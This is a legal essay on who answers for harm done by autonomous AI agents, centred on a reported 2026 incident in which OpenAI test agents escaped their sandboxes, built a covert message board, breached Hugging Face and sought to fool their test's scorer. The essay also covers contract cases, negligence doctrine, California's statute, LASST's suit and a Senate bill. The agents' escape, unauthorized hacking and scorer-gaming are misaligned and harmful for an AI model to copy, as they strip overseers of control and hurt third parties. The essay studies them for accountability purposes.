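# Liability for Autonomous AI Agents and the Competitiveness Argument for Exempting Them

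## The question, the terms and a test case

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software tools with little human direction. A chatbot might draft an email for a person to send, while an agent can also send the email, buy things, change files, or write and run programs. Agents make mistakes, and some cause other people financial loss or more serious harm. Courts and legislatures then have to decide whether the company that built the agent, the business that put it to work, or the person who gave it instructions should pay, or whether the loss should stay with whoever suffered it.

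People who argue about liability for autonomous AI agents often confuse three questions. Can an AI system itself owe legal duties, as a person or a company can? Are the people behind the system liable for what it does? Should anyone who would otherwise be liable be exempt?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A finding that software cannot owe duties would not free the company that made it, just as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite even though the dog cannot be sued. A finding that software can owe duties would not free the company either, since an employee who injures a customer can be personally at fault while the employer pays as well. And a legislature can agree that AI companies ought to answer for their agents and still vote to limit what they pay. Such a limit is an exemption, which here means any rule that frees a party from a liability or duty it would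 otherwise bear. Exemptions include complete immunity, a cap on damages, a waiver, and a safe harbour, which protects a company that meets stated conditions.

### Parties and kinds of law

The developer is the company that builds or trains the AI system. The deployer is the business that puts the system to use, and the user is the person or organisation on whose instructions the agent acts. Suppose an airline uses an AI laboratory's model to run an agent on its website, and a traveller asks the agent to rebook a flight. The laboratory is the developer, the airline is the deployer and the traveller is the user. If the agent books the wrong flight, each of them can blame the other two. One company can also fill all three roles.

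Liability is a legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying the person harmed. A driver who backs into a neighbour's parked car must pay for the repair, even though she has committed no crime. Criminal law covers wrongs that the state prosecutes and punishes. A man who drives drunk can go to prison even if he hits nothing. Most serious crimes also require a guilty state of mind, such as intent or recklessness, and this requirement is hard to apply when a program acted. Regulation consists of rules that public bodies set in advance and enforce whether or not harm has occurred, such as the requirement in many countries that cars pass regular safety inspections.

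The competitiveness argument is that legal accountability slows innovation, because companies that fear lawsuits and penalties build and release less, which gives an advantage to rivals without the same burden. Those who make this argument conclude that the law should exempt AI or bind it only lightly. The accountability view, which underlies the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), is that those who build and run AI agents must answer for the harm the agents do, as any other business must, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from a company's unsafe experiments.

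### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other people to use. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its production infrastructure, the machines that run its live service. The company did not know whose agents they were. Five days later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that they were its own.

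The agents had been taking a test that, according to OpenAI's first statement (2026), measured how well its models could hack. To see their full ability, the company had reduced the refusals that normally stop them from helping with cyberattacks. The two models tested were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no direct access to the internet. The test, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of them had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

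The agents' ability to communicate with each other was itself a failure. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the problem to May, when an agent in a training run left a note in an internal store of software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. More notes followed, and the store became an improvised message board. By 26 May some agents had used it to reach the internet, and at about that time an internal team noticed both the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and to the message board, but the on-call responders advised that nobody needed to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic knocked the store offline. OpenAI found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it, closed the routes it knew about, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

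OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage did not understand what the message board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI has conceded the point in two wordings that a lawyer would distinguish. In the technical report, it writes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the summary it released the same day, that they "should have".

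By 8 July the agents had rebuilt the message board and found another way onto the internet. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and used these and some previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI reports that they ran commands on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took full control of at least one machine, and obtained production credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents also used four accounts on four other services, and by 19 July they had gained administrator control of a research cluster inside OpenAI.

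OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. About 1,200 agents used the message board that week and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Redwood's Greenblatt (2026). Each agent ran in its own sandbox, so these figures count running copies, not different systems.

In July OpenAI said that the agents had wanted the test's solutions. METR and Redwood gave a different explanation, reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). They said that the agents had already found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. OpenAI later still named the search for solutions as a primary driver, but agreed that many agents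 continued in order to learn about the scorer. They gained nothing from this because the scorer OpenAI was using did not make the check they were trying to defeat.

OpenAI later tested whether ordinary precautions could have stopped the agents. It found that the instructions and controls used in its public ChatGPT product could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test by a factor of more than 100. The company also has monitors that read an agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, but it had not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may overstate how well the monitors would have worked, because OpenAI had by then improved them using hindsight. Still, the findings deserve some weight because they go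 against the company's own interest.

The parties disagree about how OpenAI found out that it was the attacker. OpenAI's timeline begins on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data had been affected. On 19 July one of OpenAI's own security tools flagged unusual activity. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. They contacted Hugging Face again and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in. OpenAI told the public the next day. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, however, the state writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI's version gives specific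 dates and details, and the 19 July alert does appear to have come from its own tool. But in both versions, OpenAI learned that it was the attacker a week after the worst of the attack and needed Hugging Face's help to be sure.

The same complaint also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This figure is California's account of what OpenAI told it, and it is hard to interpret because a "loss of control" might be anything from a stray internet connection to a break-in. In late July, while its review was still under way, OpenAI said publicly that it knew of no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion, and that it knew of only a small number of cases in which its models had used exposed credentials elsewhere.

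*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes some of the other episodes that the state alleges, which involve the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. In some cases, agents allegedly reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California also accuses OpenAI of withholding information from its investigators. The state has not yet proved these allegations.

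Besides making repairs, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and locked away its weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold, at what the company called significant cost. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever its more capable models are trained or tested with software tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must halt the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

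OpenAI took a further step in November, announcing in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complained that the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

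OpenAI disclosed much of this voluntarily, since the United States regulates AI companies lightly, as the newsletter Platformer pointed out. After the event, on 3 August, a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation, as the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) records. The states also told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop the tests until it could show that they were safe. The nonprofit LASST and the state of California have since gone to court. OpenAI replied to California that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory faces. Some evidence supports the claim that others face it too. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, and Anthropic had also described models that got around other companies' security, as SHOOTonline reported.

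### What makes the case hard

The case is simpler than most in one respect. OpenAI built the models, ran them and set their task, so it was the developer, deployer and user, and no court needs to divide the blame among those roles. Other features of the case fit existing law badly.

No human ordered the intrusion. OpenAI calls it a case of dangerous actions "that no human directed", and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face had by then reported the break-in to law enforcement. An investigator looking for a culprit would find an agent that described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", other agents that refused to take part, and employees who did not know about it. The human decisions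 all came earlier, when staff chose to run the tests without the usual safeguards, let the June run continue, and restarted testing on 7 July.

OpenAI had not sold the main system to anyone either. The research prototype drove most of the attack, and OpenAI says it never intended to release it. The 15 states say that OpenAI "released" an experimental model, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, but that is accurate only if "released" includes a model getting out. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, is a commercial model. Agents running on it repeated one of the exploits and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, though they did so in OpenAI's own test and without the safeguards that customers get.

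Finally, the victim was a company, and it lost mainly money. Hugging Face's disclosure describes staff working around the clock, outside forensic specialists, rebuilt machines and replaced credentials, but gives no costs. It mentions no injuries or damaged buildings. Courts have often been more reluctant to award compensation for financial losses than for bodily injury or physical damage to property.

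## The agent as a tool

On the simplest legal view, an AI agent is a tool, and what it does is the act of whoever uses it. A man who cuts down his neighbour's hedge with a chainsaw is responsible for cutting it down. In the same way, if an office manager's agent orders a hundred chairs, the manager has ordered them. The user is whoever employs the tool for their own ends, which includes a deployer, such as an airline with a chatbot, as well as a person typing instructions.

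Treating the agent as a tool requires no new law and no theory of machine minds, but it attributes only the agent's acts to its owner. Some laws make people liable only for what they knew or intended, and a tool has no knowledge or intention to attribute.

### Contracts that no human read

US lawmakers adopted the tool view for contracts long before today's AI agents existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start or respond to an action without human review. Under the act, two such programs can make a valid contract even if no human knew the terms. The drafters reasoned in an official comment that the program is a tool of the person who employs it, and that people are generally responsible for the results of the tools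 they use.

The E-SIGN Act, a federal statute of 2000, adds that a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The statute does not specify when an action is attributable. Suppose a company tells its purchasing agent to buy four laptops and the agent buys forty. If the agent were a human employee, a court would ask whether the seller could reasonably believe that the employee had authority to buy so many. If the agent is a tool, the company is in the same position as if it had typed the wrong number itself.

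The Uniform Act lets an individual who makes a slip, such as a typing error, while dealing with the other side's program undo the deal if the program gave no chance to correct it and the individual reports it promptly. This does not help a buyer whose own agent chose badly, a problem that will matter more as agents do more shopping. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) notes that Visa and OpenAI have announced a partnership to build agents that make purchases for people, and asks whether Visa will take responsibility when an agent buys something its owner did not want.

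*Quoine v B2C2* (2020), decided by Singapore's Court of Appeal, arose from automated trades that went badly wrong. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an algorithm whose individual trades nobody supervised. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's systems cut off its supply of outside prices and left very few offers on the market. B2C2's programmer had set the algorithm to use a fallback price in such conditions of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the going rate. Quoine's software calculated that two customers who had traded with borrowed funds no longer had enough collateral, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer, which was B2C2's. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, when the normal price would have been about 12. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

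Quoine's main defence was mistake. A court can set a contract aside if one side was wrong about a fundamental term and the other side knew it, and Quoine argued that nobody would knowingly have agreed to such a price. But no human at B2C2 had known about the trades while they were happening. Four of the five judges held that when programs make a contract, the court should ask what the programmer knew, from when they wrote the program until the deal was made. B2C2's programmer had not known that anyone trading at the fallback price would be doing so by mistake. The contracts therefore stood, and Quoine was liable for breaking them. Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He thought that any honest trader who had seen the trades would have realised at once that something had gone wrong, and that B2C2 should not benefit from having left the trading to a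 computer.

The majority's approach suits B2C2's algorithm because the algorithm's rules were deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produced the same output. A programmer who writes such rules can at least work out what they will do. The developer of a modern AI agent cannot, because the agent's behaviour comes from training instead of written rules. A court that asked what the developer knew would often find that the developer knew nothing about the particular trade. The trial judge in *Quoine* confined his reasoning to programs that operate in a preset way and left artificial intelligence to later cases. The official comment to the Uniform Act had also left the question open, noting that programs might one day learn and devise their own instructions, and that courts could then read the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

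### False statements

Under contract law, a party is mostly bound by what it appeared to agree to, so the missing state of mind causes problems only in unusual cases such as *Quoine*. False statements also fit the tool view fairly easily, since a business can be liable for a careless false statement even if it didn't intend to make one.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a traveller could buy a ticket at the ordinary price and claim the discount within 90 days. But its answer linked to a page that ruled out claiming the discount after travel. Moffatt flew and applied for the discount, and Air Canada refused.

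The case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. The tribunal summarized this position as a claim that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", words that Schneier attributes to the airline. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule on the linked page. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

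In *Moffatt*, Air Canada was liable for negligent misrepresentation, which is a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on. Treating the chatbot as a tool made its statement the airline's, but Rivers also had to find that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. People often cite the case as if the airline had to pay simply because the chatbot was its own. The ruling does not bind other courts.

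In June 2026 a German court applied similar reasoning to Google's AI-written search summaries. According to Schneier, the court rejected the arguments that users can check the answers themselves and that people generally know not to trust AI output blindly. It held Google liable because the summaries were "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Google had a stronger case than Air Canada for saying that the words were somebody else's, since its summaries draw on other people's web pages. But the AI rewrites what those pages contain, whereas a traditional search engine points readers to them. Schneier compares this rewriting to the work of a newspaper.

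Schneier argues that companies should be liable for what their AI writes, because they are already liable for the errors of the human writers they hire. If using software removed that liability, companies would have an incentive to replace their writers with it. He estimates that Google's summaries contain about 16,000 errors a second, based on a 10% error rate and five trillion searches a year. That figure is too high unless every search produces a summary, but a much smaller number would still expose Google to many claims.

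### California's bar on blaming the AI

California has turned the answer in *Moffatt* into a statute. Under section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

It removes only that defence. Defendants can still present evidence on causation, on foreseeability, and on whether another person or company was partly at fault. They also keep every other affirmative defence (one that defeats a claim even if the plaintiff's allegations are true), such as that the plaintiff sued too late.

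Suppose a landlord tells an agent to cut his heating bill, and during a frost the agent turns off the boiler. Pipes burst and flood the flat below. The landlord cannot defend himself by saying that the agent made the decision. He can dispute causation by arguing that the pipes had burst before the agent touched the boiler. If he had set up the agent only to compare energy tariffs, he could dispute foreseeability by arguing that nobody would have expected it to reach the boiler's controls. He can also blame the engineer who left those controls without a password.

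Courts have not yet settled how to separate the forbidden argument from the permitted ones, and the line will not always be clear, because an agent's autonomy can be evidence that its owner could not have foreseen what it did. A sensible reading would let the landlord argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent did, but would not let him treat its autonomy as a defense in itself.

Section 1714.46 also does not create a new kind of claim. A plaintiff must still prove every element of an existing claim, including the defendant's knowledge if the claim requires it. A defendant can still argue that it lacked that knowledge, because that is different from blaming the AI.

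### Hacking that nobody intended

The tool view works well when a person wants an agent to hack. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* compares this to ordering a dog to attack someone. The dog cannot form a criminal intent, so the law looks to the owner's. Likewise, someone who tells an agent to empty a stranger's bank account is guilty of whatever crime the agent carries out. But this reasoning requires the owner to have intended the crime, and OpenAI did not want its agents to break into Hugging Face. It wanted to measure how well they could hack inside a sealed test.

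The central offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal hacking law in the United States, cover anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation or knowingly sends harmful code intending to cause damage. The act also punishes reckless damage, but only when it follows an intentional break-in, so it does not cover someone who carelessly supervises a program that then breaks in on its own. British law has much the same difficulty. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that the basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to act "with intent to secure access" to a program or data.

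*OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that what the agents did to Hugging Face would probably have broken the American act if a human had done it. It also identifies a possible gap in the British act, over whether it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system that can do real harm online.

Two American law professors have described the gap. Paul Ohm of Georgetown University told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit the use of hacking laws, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston told Bloomberg that an agent might do something for which a person could be prosecuted, and still "no one could be liable under current law", according to the summary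 of Bloomberg's report in Stanciuc's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026).

Weil's warning is persuasive for hacking offences and for civil claims that depend on proving one, but not for the law as a whole. Ohm told the same hearing that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices could still provide a basis for holding AI companies to account. Both can apply without proof that anyone meant to do harm.

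If the agents are tools, their own state of mind cannot fill the gap, because a tool's knowledge does not count. The majority in *Quoine* considered what the programmer knew, not the program. Some of the agents did leave a written record of their state of mind, or of something that resembles it. METR's report on the incident, which LASST quotes in its complaint, describes reasoning in which agents recognised their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". A prosecutor who found those words in a human hacker's notes would have little trouble proving knowledge. To attribute what the agents "knew" to OpenAI, however, a court would have to treat them more like employees than tools, a comparison Weil rejects because models are neither people nor employees.

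### LASST's suit against OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites CNBC reporting that the suit appears to be the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its rogue systems.

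LASST relies on California's hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (Penal Code section 502). According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), it alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers without permission or caused others to access them, took or used data, and introduced a "computer contaminant". LASST cites section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from answering that the agents did the hacking. It argues that OpenAI is responsible because it both developed and deployed the AI.

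That should defeat the claim that the intrusion was the agents' act and not OpenAI's, but LASST must still prove that the access was made "knowingly". *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST tries to do this in two ways. It alleges that the agents themselves acted knowingly, which runs into the problem of attributing a state of mind to a tool. It also alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

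In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind only if they believe a fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The court added that recklessness and negligence are not enough.

California's courts need not apply the same test, but it shows how much LASST may have to prove. In LASST's favour, OpenAI switched off safeguards against hacking and gave the agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. Staff had also seen forbidden internet access in May. But OpenAI tried to contain the agents before it restarted the tests, and it says its leaders had misread the warning signs. That seems more like carelessness, perhaps serious, than a decision not to look. Internal messages could change that assessment if the case gets far enough for LASST to obtain them.

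LASST also has to explain why it is the one suing. Section 502 allows the owner or lessee of a computer system or data to bring a civil claim for its losses. Hugging Face fits that description but is not a party to the case. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that his group sued because Hugging Face had not acted, for what he called "structural reasons".

LASST therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties challenge business practices that break other laws and have cost them money or property. According to Bot Mutiny, the loss LASST claims is staff time. LASST says it diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the incident, and that it has given three briefings.

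This has some support in case law. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can sue under this law if it diverts staff time to counter a threat to its mission, as long as the work is not simply preparation for the lawsuit. OpenAI will probably argue that explaining AI incidents to regulators and the public is LASST's purpose.

LASST seeks an injunction that would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. LASST is not seeking damages, which the Unfair Competition Law would not provide. Whitmer told Axios that he hopes an order would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop AI.

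The proposed wording is weak because it repeats the requirement that caused the difficulty. If OpenAI did not knowingly cause the July intrusion, another one like it might not violate the order. LASST also asks for a broader ban on unlawful or unfair business practices, arguing that making outsiders bear the consequences of unsafe decisions is unfair in itself. That claim could survive even if the hacking claim fails, since a practice can be unfair under the statute without breaking another law.

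OpenAI acknowledges that the Hugging Face breach was serious but calls the suit "completely without merit". No ruling has been reported as of early December 2026.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

The day after LASST sued, Ohm testified at a hearing on attacks by rogue AI agents. Senator Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired it, put his position in lay terms as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Most of the other Republicans on the subcommittee emphasised the need to keep up with China. Hawley had invited Sam Altman, who did not attend.

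LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested Congress amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that people could sue developers and deployers for losses when an AI agent carries out a cyberattack. Victims can already sue under the act, but they must show that the defendant violated it, which usually raises the problem of intent again. The act also does not allow claims for negligent software design. Ohm's proposal would therefore need to change who counts as a violator, or create a claim that does not require a violation.

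On 1 October Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the same statute and make both operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking, with criminal as well as civil penalties. An operator is roughly what the law of tools would call the person using the agent, and can be a deployer or a user. (A separate House proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports.)

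The bill would require a different state of mind for operators than for developers, according to 葉's (2026) summary in Chinese, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss through hacking. Developers would be liable if they knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place against it. The bill would also let the US attorney general and state attorneys general prosecute operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit hacking offences.

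Roll Call described Hawley's plans differently, as liability for "reckless design" by AI firms and "reckless deployment" by users. The difference matters most for developers. A reckless person knows of a serious risk and takes it anyway, like a driver who sees a red light and drives through it, hoping the road is clear. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which would also cover a driver who never noticed the light. If 葉's summary is accurate, a developer could face criminal charges for a danger it overlooked, while an operator's liability would require actual knowledge. Criminal liability for mere negligence is unusual and would probably draw strong opposition.

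The Hugging Face incident shows how the bill would fill the gap. As the developer, OpenAI plainly knew that its agents could hack, because it was testing how well they did so. The dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable. OpenAI itself found that monitors it had not switched on could have given more than a day's warning, which would count heavily against it. The case against OpenAI as operator would be harder to make. A prosecutor would point to the decision to restart the tests after something had taken control of the package store, and OpenAI would reply that it believed it had fixed the problem. Neither case would require proof that a human wanted to break into Hugging Face.

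Most cases against other developers would probably also depend on whether their safeguards were reasonable. Any company that builds a leading model knows, or ought to know, that the model has some ability to hack, so the test's knowledge requirement would exclude few of them. Companies that publish their models' weights would face a particular difficulty, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, and a court would have to decide whether such safeguards were reasonable.

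The bill could not support a prosecution over the July intrusion, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. Reports differ on whether the senators had formally introduced it or only announced it. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it in the next Congress.

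## Negligence and public nuisance

Someone can be negligent without meaning any harm, so a negligence claim over the Hugging Face intrusion would not depend on what OpenAI or its agents intended. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty by acting carelessly, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind. For Hugging Face, whose losses were mainly financial, the last may be the hardest to prove.

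### Who owes a duty

In American law, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes reasonable care to the people at risk. A company that trains or runs an AI agent owes this duty just as a company that runs lorries does, whether or not it sold the agent to anyone. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), considers this a major advantage of negligence over product liability, which applies only to things a business sells or distributes. OpenAI never distributed the research prototype that led the July attack.

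The duty can also extend to crimes committed by others. In 2008 Florida's Supreme Court held that a laboratory that kept anthrax had to take care to prevent anyone from stealing it and using it to kill. Ramakrishnan argues that, by the same reasoning, a developer that stores a dangerous model carelessly could be liable for what a thief does with it.

The position of deployers is less certain. Maarten Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, points out that many already owe a duty because of what they do. A doctor owes a duty to patients whether or not an AI agent helps with the diagnosis, as does a company to customers who rely on its chatbot. But a business that uses an agent to screen job applicants may owe them no duty in negligence.

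### Breach and the Hand formula

In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The employee who should have been on board had been away for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless in leaving it unattended. He compared the burden of taking a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

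B < P × L.

Hand decided that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the burden of a precaution has to be compared with the reduction in expected loss. Suppose that better containment for an AI laboratory's tests would cost $2 million a year and would cut the yearly chance of a $100 million intrusion from 5% to 1%. The expected loss would fall from $5 million to $1 million a year. Because the containment would save other people $4 million a year on average, the laboratory is negligent if it doesn't adopt it. If the containment only cut the chance to 4%, it would save $1 million a year on average, and the laboratory could reasonably do without it. With these figures, the claimant has to show that the precaution would have cut the yearly chance of an intrusion by more than two percentage points.

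A real claimant would first have to name a precaution and estimate its burden, including expense, delay and lost usefulness. Restoring the refusals that OpenAI had reduced would have cost little money, but it would have spoiled a test of how well the models could hack. Running the chain-of-thought monitors that OpenAI already had would probably have interfered with the test much less, so a claim based on the monitors would be stronger.

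The probabilities are harder to establish, because there is no long record of AI agents escaping from tests. The best evidence is probably in the developer's files. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that, by California's count, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 losses of control. To estimate a probability from this count, a claimant would also need to know how many tests OpenAI ran and how many of the escapes could have done serious damage.

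The claimant must also estimate the loss that could have been expected before the tests, counting everyone they put at risk. What Hugging Face spent on repairs would be only a small part of that loss, because an agent that can break into one company's servers might have broken into a hospital's.

Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's later reforms to prove negligence. California's Evidence Code bars claimants from using repairs made after an accident for that purpose, because companies would otherwise hesitate to make them. Hugging Face might still be able to use OpenAI's estimate of how early its monitors would have raised the alarm, because the estimate comes from an investigation and courts have often allowed such evidence.

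Jurors do not usually see the formula. Under California's standard instruction, they decide what a reasonably careful person would have done in the defendant's situation. They may consider what other companies do, but that does not settle the matter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tugboat owners liable for failing to carry working radios that would have warned of a storm, even though few tugs had them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. OpenAI's answer that every major laboratory has trouble controlling its agents would therefore be relevant to a negligence claim but would not defeat it.

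### A known danger and an unforeseen act

A defendant is not negligent for ignoring a risk that no reasonable person would have foreseen. Developers cannot list in advance everything an AI agent might do, so they appear at first to have a good defence.

But the law generally requires only that the kind of harm was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp in, and the vapour exploded and burned him badly. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords held it was enough that a child might foreseeably burn himself on a lamp.

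Although OpenAI could not have known that its agents would attack Hugging Face to learn about a scorer, it knew that they were good at hacking, that it had removed some of their restraints and that some had already reached the internet. The California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" for much the same reasons. Section 1714.46 leaves OpenAI free to contest foreseeability, but on these facts it would probably lose.

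The argument is harder to make when a developer knows that something may go wrong but cannot prevent it. Gabriel Weil argues that a negligence claim then fails, because a court cannot name a reasonable precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that the developer may have been careless in going ahead at all. He quotes a British judge, Lord Reid, who said of a cricket ground that if people could not play there without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. In the cases he found, developers said that they had taken reasonable precautions.

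Ramakrishnan is right that the law permits such a finding, but Weil's practical concern remains. A jury can readily decide that a company should have switched on a monitor, but judges may be reluctant to let a jury make the much larger judgment that the company should not have built its most advanced model.

### Proving the cause

Tracing an agent's decision through the billions of numbers in its model is often impossible, but this matters less than people tend to assume. Courts decide cases about careless drivers without knowing what happened in the driver's brain, as Ramakrishnan observes, and an agent's logs may record its actions in far more detail than any witness could.

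Besides proving that the agent did the damage, the claimant must show that the developer's carelessness caused it. Suppose a developer skips a round of safety tests, and its model then gives someone advice that injures them. If the tests would have missed the problem, skipping them did not cause the injury. Weil thinks claimants will often fail to prove that link because nobody can say what the skipped tests would have found.

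Ramakrishnan answers that courts have dealt with similar gaps by relaxing the rules of proof. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, some courts presume that the customer would have followed a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman died of a rare lung disease after a naval hospital prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. Nobody could prove that the excess had caused the disease. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a court may infer that the negligence caused it. Herbosch compares the problem to medical malpractice, where it is often uncertain whether better treatment would have saved the patient.

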